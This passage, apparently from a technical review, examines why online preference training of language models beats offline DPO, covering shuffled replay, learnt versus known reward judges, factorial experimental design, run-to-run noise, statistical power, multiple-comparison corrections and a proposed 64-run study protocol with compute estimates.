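This result is the opposite of Sun and colleagues' finding that online training with a learnt reward did far worse than offline training with the judge's scores. Learnt rewards therefore don't always fail online. The studies differ in datasets, model sizes and reward model quality, and it is unclear which of these differences reverses the outcome.

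The team then tested five explanations for the online advantage.

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stored data cover too few kinds of answer | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them, and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The stored answers are poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | The win rate stayed low |
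| Offline policies are less accurate at picking the better answer | Compare accuracy on pairs with win rate | The proxy was more accurate than the policies, but a policy's accuracy hardly predicted its win rate |
| The contrastive loss is at fault | Train only to imitate the better answer in each pair | The gap remained on most datasets |
| The policy is too small | Repeat with 3B and 11B policies | The gap narrowed slowly |

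The shuffled replay is the most informative of these tests. Replaying an online run's pairs in their original order reproduces that run exactly, because the starting model and every update are the same. Shuffling changes only the order in which the policy trains on the same answers and proxy labels, so the resulting drop must come from the timing of the answers. This arm also combines a learnt reward with offline training, as the missing arm would, but a developer could get its answers only by doing the online run first.

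Light shuffling of the order did not affect performance, but heavier shuffling lowered it. Order mattered less with the loss that imitates the better answer, where shuffled replay did about as well as online training. With larger policies, shuffled replay also came closer to online training on two of three tasks, so timing may matter less for current models, which are far larger than 770 million parameters.

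### Why the timing of an answer could matter

A simple policy shows how. Suppose the policy chooses among possible answers through a softmax over adjustable scores, and let $\bar r$ be its average reward. A pairwise loss raises the preferred answer's score by a small amount $\delta$ and lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount. The average reward then changes by approximately

$$\Delta \bar r \approx \delta\,\big[\pi_w\,(r_w - \bar r) - \pi_l\,(r_l - \bar r)\big]$$

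where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities that the policy currently gives the two answers. An update on answers that the policy almost never writes has almost no effect on what it does write.

Suppose a policy has an average reward of 0 and is trained on a stored pair from a much stronger model, with rewards of 3 and 2. If the policy gives each answer a probability of 0.1%, its average reward rises by only $0.001\delta$. Part of the update is harmful, because it lowers the probability of the second answer, which is far better than the policy's average. For a fresh pair with rewards of 1 and −1, and a probability of 5% each, the rise is $0.1\delta$, a hundred times as large.

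Fresh rejected answers have another advantage late in training. Once the policy has almost stopped producing a bad stored answer, lowering its probability further achieves nothing, whereas fresh samples include the mistakes the policy still makes. In a real network, answers share weights, so training on a stored pair can also change the probability of similar answers, and the difference between stored and fresh answers will be less extreme.

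The formula fits the DeepMind team's tests of different datasets. Pairs from the finished online policy helped little; their answers were good, but the SFT model rarely wrote them. Datasets with at least one answer per pair from the SFT model, or from something close to it, worked best. A large difference in quality between the two answers was not enough by itself to make a dataset work well.

### The same loss and the same human labels

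The online advantage with a learnt reward model is puzzling, because the reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond its training labels, which offline training uses directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions training through a reward model has no advantage. Fitting a reward model and running DPO both maximise the likelihood of the same labels. If optimisation is perfect and the two methods can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, they find the same best fit, and the optimal policy for the reward model is the one that DPO would have found.

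They then ran the comparison with Pythia language models on summaries of Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and learnt from the same human preferences. In the online arm, the current policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the top- and bottom-ranked summaries. Both arms used the same hyperparameters and number of steps. GPT-4o preferred the online models across three random seeds. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

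Swamy and colleagues stress that only the training data changed, but the answers were fresher and the number of candidates also rose. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 25 answers lie on average 3.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two random answers. The procedure also appears to sample once per round rather than at every step, which makes it closer to Sun and colleagues' offline iterations than to their online arm.

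One of their follow-up tests nearly fills the missing cell. They built a narrower dataset from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, and ran offline DPO on it. Online DPO from the SFT model did no better than this offline run. Both runs trained on the SFT model's summaries and differed mainly in whether GPT-4o or the learnt reward model judged them. On this task, the learnt model was good enough for stored answers, although a wider choice of candidates may have hidden some of its errors. The result also suggests that the online lead in the first round came mostly from which model wrote the summaries.

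A second round of training, starting from the offline DPO policy, still produced a gain. That round used both new summaries and labels from the reward model, so either could have caused the gain. Relabelling the old SFT summaries with the reward model and continuing from the same DPO policy would separate the two effects. If this produced the same gain, new summaries would be unnecessary, whereas if it produced none, the reward model would help only on summaries from the current policy.

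### Coverage, freshness or easier verification

"Coverage" can mean either the variety of answers in the training data or control over answers that the data leave out. Shuffled replay tests the effect of variety directly, and variety explains little of the gap for small policies with the IPO loss. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) shows that offline methods need broader data than online ones, because a loss on stored pairs can't properly restrain the policy on answers outside those pairs. The paper's hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and uses fresh, unlabelled samples only to measure and penalise KL divergence.

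HyPO did better than DPO, so controlling drift accounts for some of the online advantage. Swamy and colleagues doubt that it accounts for all of it, because adding a drift penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap to online methods, and because their own online and offline arms used the same regulariser. The second reason is weaker, since the same regulariser restrains the policy on different answers when the data differ.

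The evidence for freshness is more direct, because shuffled replay holds the answers and labels fixed. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds support by comparing offline, semi-online and online DPO on tasks with and without checkable answers. In the semi-online version, the model that generates the answers receives the latest weights only at intervals. Semi-online DPO came close to fully online DPO, and both beat offline DPO. Slightly old answers therefore worked nearly as well as new ones, which agrees with the light-shuffling result. Online DPO also performed about as well as GRPO, which suggests that much of the usual gap between DPO and reinforcement learning comes from sampling rather than the loss.

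Swamy and colleagues favour a third explanation, that checking an answer is often easier than writing one. In their maze example, a reward model that judges finished routes needs to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to learn the right direction at every junction. If simpler functions take fewer examples to learn, the reward model will learn the rule from fewer examples than the policy would need to learn the route. Online training then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

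Their reward-model tests are consistent with this. They compared an explicit reward model, a model that sums the policy's token log-probabilities without a reference policy, and DPO's implicit reward on the same preferences. The explicit model was the most accurate on held-out pairs and DPO's the least. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many new summaries. The results for the second model show that scoring token by token and using a reference policy each reduced accuracy somewhat. Comparing only the explicit and implicit rewards can't separate these two effects.

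Swamy and colleagues also argue against freshness as a cause, on the grounds that sampling from the policy creates no new information about preferences. That is true with a learnt reward model, but sampling can help without adding information. The formula for $\Delta \bar r$ contains the policy's current probabilities, and fresh samples direct the updates to answers that the policy produces. To test a related idea, they nearly tripled the number of prompts in online DPO and found almost no improvement. More prompts do not make the answers fresher, so this result does little to weaken the freshness explanation.

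Easier verification can't explain the drop after shuffling, because the same proxy had judged the same pairs, but it can explain why a reward model trained on old labels is still useful for new answers. The two causes may well work together: the reward model provides judgements that carry over to new answers, and fresh sampling determines which answers need judging. In Sun and colleagues' runs with the known judge, both causes favour online training because the answers are fresh and the judge is exact, so those runs can't show which matters more.

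Theory gives no reason to expect one method to win in every setting. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* finds that a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, DPO, or online DPO can each perform best when the reward model or the policy cannot represent the truth. Online DPO can beat both of the others when the reward model and the policy have the same limitations. The paper also constructs a case in which the true reward is sparse in a hidden way and learning a reward model takes far fewer examples than DPO, much as the verification account would predict. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* reports a related result for imitation learning, where offline training already matches the expert if the student model can represent the expert's behaviour.

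## Laying out the grid, counting the runs and testing the differences

If the best method depends on the setting, an experiment that changes one choice at a time from a single baseline can lead to the wrong conclusion. A factorial design avoids this by training a model for every combination of the choices. It also gets more information from each run, but runs still need to be repeated. Many published comparisons have too few repeats to detect the differences they discuss.

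### What one change at a time misses

Sun and colleagues' experiments with the known judge and four responses per prompt form a grid for each model size, with two losses and two ways of collecting responses. These are the win rates on the lmsys test prompts:

| Model and loss | Offline | Online | Gain from going online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, squares | 60.1% | 77.9% | 17.8 |
| 8B, backward KL | 70.2% | 78.6% | 8.4 |
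| 70B, squares | 76.1% | 78.5% | 2.4 |
| 70B, backward KL | 77.1% | 85.7% | 8.6 |

An experimenter who changes one factor at a time might start from the offline squared loss at 8B. Switching to backward KL alone adds 10.1 points and going online alone adds 17.8, so the experimenter would expect both changes together to give 88.0%, but the model with both scored 78.6%. At 70B the same changes add only 1.0 and 2.4 points separately, so the experimenter would probably drop them, even though together they add 9.6 points.

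The interaction is the difference between the two online gains:

$$I = (y_{\text{sq, on}} - y_{\text{sq, off}}) - (y_{\text{bwd, on}} - y_{\text{bwd, off}})$$

Going online improved the test win rate by 9.4 points more for the squared loss than for backward KL at 8B, but by 6.2 points less at 70B. On AlpacaEval, the corresponding differences are +5.4 and −1.8 points, and the average rewards on both sets of prompts show the same signs. The signs also stay the same when the test win rates are converted to log-odds, so the pattern is not an effect of the 100% ceiling.

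The 8B interaction is too large for noise to explain. The published intervals combine to about ±1.6 points for variation between runs, and the choice of 1,024 prompts adds at most about ±5.4. The wider online search at 8B may still have inflated the squared loss's gain. At 70B, each cell is a single run, and several of the RLOO runs crashed. If runs at 70B vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the total margin of error is about ±6.3, as large as the interaction. The change of sign is therefore not reliable without repeated runs.

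A factorial grid also needs fewer runs than changing one factor at a time, because every run helps estimate the effect of every factor. With three factors of two settings each and two runs in each of the eight cells, the grid takes 16 runs. Each main effect, the average effect of one factor over all settings of the others, compares eight runs with the other eight. Changing one factor at a time takes 32 runs for the same precision, eight of the baseline and eight of each of the three changed versions. Medical researchers use grids for this reason. The trial protocol *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* calls for 512 participants to test five components, where five separate experiments would need 2,560.

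*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example where a one-at-a-time design revealed two influential variables. A factorial design with slightly fewer experiments revealed those two, a third, and an interaction between the third and one of the first two. Its confidence intervals were also about 33% narrower.

Detecting an interaction in the eight-cell grid takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size, because a difference of differences has twice the standard error of a main effect. A large interaction also makes the main effect less useful. For example, the average online gain at 8B is 13.1 points, which does not match the gain under either loss.

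### A study of about 240 runs

Li's study, a single-author preprint from March 2026, covers far more losses than NVIDIA's. It uses oxRL, a framework in which 51 algorithms share code for loading models, feeding in data and evaluating results. Li did about 240 training runs, starting from Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5B to 7B parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and the main score is the share of the benchmark's 1,319 test problems that a model solves. One part of the study compares eight algorithms at up to four sizes. Another trains DPO and 19 variants of it five times each at 1.5B.

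None of the 19 alternatives significantly beat DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, and SimPO was significantly worse than DPO at 38.2%. Methods also differed much less on tasks outside the training data. In the comparison of algorithms, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of harder problems. Li reports that the ranking changes on MATH, but with 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the new ranking may be due to chance alone.

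The rankings on GSM8K also change with model size. "Strict" scoring requires the expected answer format, while "flexible" scoring also accepts a correct number in other formats.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | Not reported |
| SFT | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | Not run | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
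| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Between 3B and 7B, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) drops from first place to last, while SimPO moves from last to first. SimPO's rise is largely due to format, since under flexible scoring it ranks fourth of five at 7B and DPO ranks first. SFT's ranking falls under either scoring rule.

Answer format also dominates the 3B results. The 3B starting model solved 62.9% of the problems under flexible scoring but only 10.7% under strict scoring. In the original runs, training lowered the flexible score to between 40.6% and 44.3%, so these runs are poor evidence of which method teaches mathematics best.

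Li used full fine-tuning up to 3B and LoRA at 7B, so the reversal could come from the type of fine-tuning. To check, Li trained 3B models both ways and calls the design a 2 × 2 factorial. But Li did no full fine-tuning at 7B, so the design has only three of the four cells and cannot show whether LoRA's effect depends on model size. At 3B, the two types of fine-tuning differed by at most 1.6 points, on scores that mostly reflect format.

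Li also found that a bug had made supposedly independent runs identical. The framework never passed its random seed to the PyTorch component that orders the training data, so that component always used its default seed. Three DPO runs at 1.5B with different seeds all scored exactly 51.18%. After the fix, three new runs scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, all below the original. Li retrained five methods at 1.5B, and their order stayed the same. But the 7B runs predate the fix, so each 7B score is in effect a single run. At that size, SimPO leads DPO on the strict score by 26 problems out of 1,319.

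An experimenter can catch this kind of bug before a large study by training twice with different seeds and confirming that the weights differ.

### What five runs can detect

Li states that five runs per arm give 80% power to detect a gap of 1 point. Power is the probability of a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each arm has $n$ runs, the gap between two arms has the standard error

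$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The standard deviation of DPO's five runs was 2.27 points, which gives a standard error of 1.44 for the difference between two such arms. With so few runs, 80% power requires a true gap of about 3.2 standard errors, or 4.6 points. Li's Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the 19 comparisons, which raises the required gap to nearly 8 points. Detecting a 1-point gap would take more than 80 runs per arm even without the correction.

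ORPO's 4.1-point lead is therefore unresolved. Its 95% interval is 1.3 to 6.9 points when the comparison is taken alone, but the correction widens it to about −2 to +10, which includes zero.

The reported standard deviation may not measure variation between seeds. Twelve of the 20 variants ended with identical losses in all five runs, which suggests the same seed bug, yet every variant's accuracy differed between runs. Li doesn't explain this discrepancy. DPO's three runs after the fix had a smaller standard deviation of 0.75 points. (Li reports 0.61, dividing by the number of runs instead of one less.) Even with a standard deviation of 0.75, five runs per arm could detect only gaps of about 1.5 points or more.

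Estimates from other set-ups vary just as widely. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, measured about 5 points. The table gives the approximate number of runs per arm needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold.

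| Standard deviation between runs | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.3 | 84 | 22 | 11 |
| 5 | 393 | 99 | 44 |

The required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so copying the standard deviation from another paper can make the planned number wrong by a factor of a hundred. Estimating the standard deviation from a pilot is safer, although with eight pilot runs the true value could still be anywhere from about two-thirds to twice the estimate.

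Li's one significant result may come from unsuitable settings. Li ran each variant at what the preprint calls the published defaults, which for SimPO were a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.5. But SimPO's inventors used a beta of 2 or 2.5, and PyTorch's documentation lists the same range as typical. The inventors' settings put the per-token log-probability margin that SimPO targets, $\gamma/\beta$, between 0.12 and 0.8. Li's put it at 5, which would make preferred tokens about 150 times as probable as rejected ones on average. Few pairs could reach that margin, so training keeps widening the gap in pairs that the model already ranks correctly, with no reference policy to limit how far the model shifts.

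Other variants also showed signs of poor settings. SPPO's loss rose to 84, and Cal-DPO's ended between 10 and 45. Li argues that tuning probably wouldn't change the overall conclusion, but the sweep can't test this because it didn't include tuning for any of the variants. Li's estimate that the choice of loss is worth about 1 point also needs revision, because DPO, IPO and KTO were within 1.2 points of each other at 1.5B before the bug fix and within 3.2 points after it.

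### Noise from runs, prompts and judges

Two runs with the same settings produce different models if their data order or random initial values differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats repeated runs of one recipe as a control condition and calls their spread the noise floor. That spread was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions. *Signal and Noise* (2025) separates this seed noise from the fluctuation between checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute to measure. *What Broke & Why* warns against using checkpoint fluctuation to decide how many seeds a study needs.

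Another mistake is to repeat the evaluation but not the training. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports means over five seeds for DPO and competing methods, but those seeds control how the trained models sample their answers. The resulting intervals therefore don't measure variation between training runs.

The training data can affect results more than the seed does. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents on three independent draws of data, with eight seeds each. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data draw and unexplained differences between runs. An ablation that reuses one dataset for every run gives a fair comparison on that dataset, but its intervals don't account for how results would vary with new data.

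Repeated training does not remove prompt noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 questions correctly. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

Comparing the arms on the same prompts reduces this noise. The experimenter subtracts one arm's score from the other's on each prompt, which cancels the difficulty that both arms share, and calculates the standard error from those differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this wherever practicable, because the same questions are usually hard for both models and pairing adds precision without requiring more data. In Wang's example with the 164 problems of the HumanEval coding benchmark, a gap must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing,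 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging several answers to each question.

For two arms with $R$ runs each, $P$ shared prompts and $m$ answers per prompt from each run, the variance of the measured gap is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) \approx \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\omega^2}{P} + \frac{2s^2}{RPm}$$

Here $\omega$ is the standard deviation across prompts of the true difference between the arms, and $s$ is the variation between answers to the same prompt. Suppose $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 1.5 points, $\omega$ is 25 and $s$ is 40.

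| Runs per arm | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 1 | 1.0 |

Quadrupling the prompts helps almost as much as quadrupling the runs and needs no extra training. But with four runs per arm, more prompts can't bring the standard error below 1.06, because the first term in the formula doesn't depend on $P$.

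A paired test could also help assess SimPO's 26-problem lead at 7B. The test uses only the problems that exactly one of the two models solved. If there were 150 such problems, SimPO solved 88 and DPO 62, a gap of 2.1 standard errors. If there were 250, the gap would be 1.6 and no longer significant. Li released the raw outputs, so anyone can count these problems, but even a significant result would apply only to those two training runs.

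A test that contains related prompts, such as ten translations of each question, has fewer independent observations than prompts, so its standard error needs to account for the grouping. Miller found that this adjustment roughly tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

An AI judge adds noise if its verdict changes when it evaluates the same answers again or sees them in a different order. Averaging several verdicts over both orders reduces this noise, but does not reduce a consistent bias such as a preference for long answers. A fixed reward model used as the known judge adds no noise of this type.

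These omissions add up. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the true values would be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. The paper's own method includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. If such a test finds significant differences much more than 5% of the time, the error bars are too narrow.

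### Claims of no difference

A non-significant result can mean that two methods are equally good or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, say that mistaking the second case for the first is one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. An equivalence test separates the two cases. The experimenter first chooses $\delta$, the smallest gap that would matter in practice. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends then running two one-sided tests, one of whether the true gap is above $-\delta$ and the other of whether it is below $+\delta$. If both are significant at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent for practical purposes. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

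Li's data don't show equivalence at any useful precision. The variant closest to DPO, a hinge loss, scored 0.11 points higher, but the 90% interval for that gap runs from −2.7 to +2.9. Establishing equivalence within 2 points would take about 23 runs per arm, assuming DPO's standard deviation and a true gap of zero.

Sun and colleagues' finding about the number of responses, K, has the same weakness. With backward KL at 8B, increasing K from 2 to 4 raised the test win rate by 1.1 points. If the standard error, including variation across both runs and prompts, is 1.5 points, the 90% interval is −1.4 to +3.6 points. The data would then show neither a difference nor equivalence within 3 points.

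The experimenter has to choose $\delta$ before seeing the results, since a bound chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to fit them. A developer might set it at the smallest gain that would justify switching to a more expensive method.

### Many comparisons

If 19 losses are all exactly as good as DPO and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears significantly different at the 5% level is 62%. Bonferroni's correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

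The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $iq/m$, where $q$ is the acceptable share. It then declares the results with the $i$ smallest p-values significant.

Li's conclusion depends partly on this choice. The four smallest p-values are for SimPO (below 0.0001), ORPO (0.0134), DPOP (0.0189) and AlphaPO (0.0204). Only SimPO is significant under Bonferroni, Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg with $q$ at 5%. Raising $q$ to 10% in Benjamini–Hochberg puts the limit for the fourth p-value at 0.0211, so all four pass, and ORPO and DPOP count as better than DPO. This is a good reason to repeat those two comparisons with more runs, but not yet a reason to prefer either loss.

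A correction for multiple comparisons must cover every comparison made, including those the paper doesn't report. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, applies Holm's or Benjamini and Hochberg's method to all pairs of models. A screening study can be more lenient if a second study follows. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* uses a 10% significance threshold to avoid discarding useful components too early. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) applies no correction in its first factorial phase, but draws conclusions only from effects that recur at full scale and on new models and data.

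When many arms share one baseline, extra runs of the baseline make every comparison more precise. For 19 comparisons, the baseline should have about $\sqrt{19}$, or 4.4, times as many runs as each alternative. Twenty runs of DPO and four of each variant would have taken 96 runs instead of Li's 100 and reduced the standard error of each comparison by 13%.

### A protocol for objective, K and reward source

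A study of three choices can apply all of this at a moderate cost. The grid has eight cells, all trained offline:

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Leave-one-out squares | Backward KL |
| K | 2 | 4 |
| Reward source | Known judge | Learnt reward model |

Both losses accept scores and any number of responses, so every cell in the grid can be run. The grid also includes offline training on a learnt reward model's scores, the combination that Sun and colleagues left out.

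Every cell starts from the same SFT checkpoint, which also serves as the reference policy. The SFT model generates eight responses to each prompt, and each cell trains on a random subset of K. All cells use the same prompts, number of prompts per batch, number of steps and optimiser. The cells with K = 4 use twice as many responses as those with K = 2, so the study measures the effect of K with the set of prompts held fixed. The known judge labels a separate set of prompts for training the reward models. The experimenter rescales each reward model's scores so that their average spread within a prompt matches the judge's, and reports the selected eta.

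For tuning, each cell gets 12 settings that vary the learning rate together with beta (and eta for backward KL). The best two settings get two more runs each, to reduce the chance of picking one that did well by luck. The known judge selects the final setting using validation prompts. If a range is extended, every cell gets the same number of extra runs.

The final experiment has eight blocks, each with a new draw of training prompts, a new data order and a newly trained reward model. All eight cells run in every block, for a total of 64 runs. Comparing cells within a block cancels the differences between blocks, and the spread across blocks shows how the results vary with new data.

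The known judge scores each model's answers to 4,096 new prompts, one per prompt. The main measure is the win rate over the SFT model. The experimenter also records average reward, KL divergence and answer length, and regrades the answers with a second, unrelated judge.

The plan specifies tests of three main effects and three two-way interactions, with Holm's correction over all six. Each main effect compares 32 runs with 32 others. With a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs and an $\omega$ of 25, the standard error of a main effect is about 0.7 points. Under the stricter Bonferroni threshold, the study has 80% power to detect main effects of about 2.4 points and interactions of about 4.8. The equivalence bound for main effects is 2.5 points. The analysis resamples both blocks and prompts, because resampling prompts alone would ignore the variation between runs. The three-way interaction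 is too noisy to test at this size, so the report gives only its estimate and interval.

The experimenter repeats the grid at a second scale, 7B, and tunes it separately because good settings often don't transfer between sizes. To limit compute, the experimenter tries six settings per cell, then runs the best two once more. The final runs again use eight blocks, so that the results at both sizes have the same precision.

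The compute estimates are based on Li's run times on one H100 GPU, which were about 20 minutes for DPO at 1.5B and six hours at 7B with LoRA. If K = 4 doubles the training time, as assumed here, the average run takes 0.5 GPU-hours at 1.5B and 9 at 7B. The allowances for preparation and evaluation are rough.

| Stage | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, judge scores and reward models | 20 GPU-hours | 60 GPU-hours |
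| Tuning | 128 runs, 64 GPU-hours | 64 runs, 576 GPU-hours |
| Final runs | 64 runs, 32 GPU-hours | 64 runs, 576 GPU-hours |
| Evaluation | 96 GPU-hours | 64 GPU-hours |
| Total | 212 GPU-hours | 1,276 GPU-hours |

At Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour, the whole study costs about $4,500. But Li's runs were short, at about 150 updates by the stated settings, and runs ten times as long would raise the total to about $38,000. If the budget covers only one model size, the developer should choose the one closest to the model they intend to release.

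**Conclusions.** Before the final runs begin, the experimenter publishes the plan and the conclusion that each result will support:

| Result for one choice | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Significant main effect with the same sign at both sizes | The choice matters in this set-up |
| Significant, but with a 90% interval inside ±2.5 points | The difference is real but too small to matter |
| Not significant, with a 90% interval inside ±2.5 points | The two settings are equivalent in practice |
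| Not significant, with a wider interval | Unresolved, and the report gives the number of runs needed |
| Significant interaction with another choice | The report gives the effect separately for each setting of the other choice, with no overall winner |
| Significant effects with opposite signs at the two sizes | The ranking depends on model size, and the report recommends neither setting in general |
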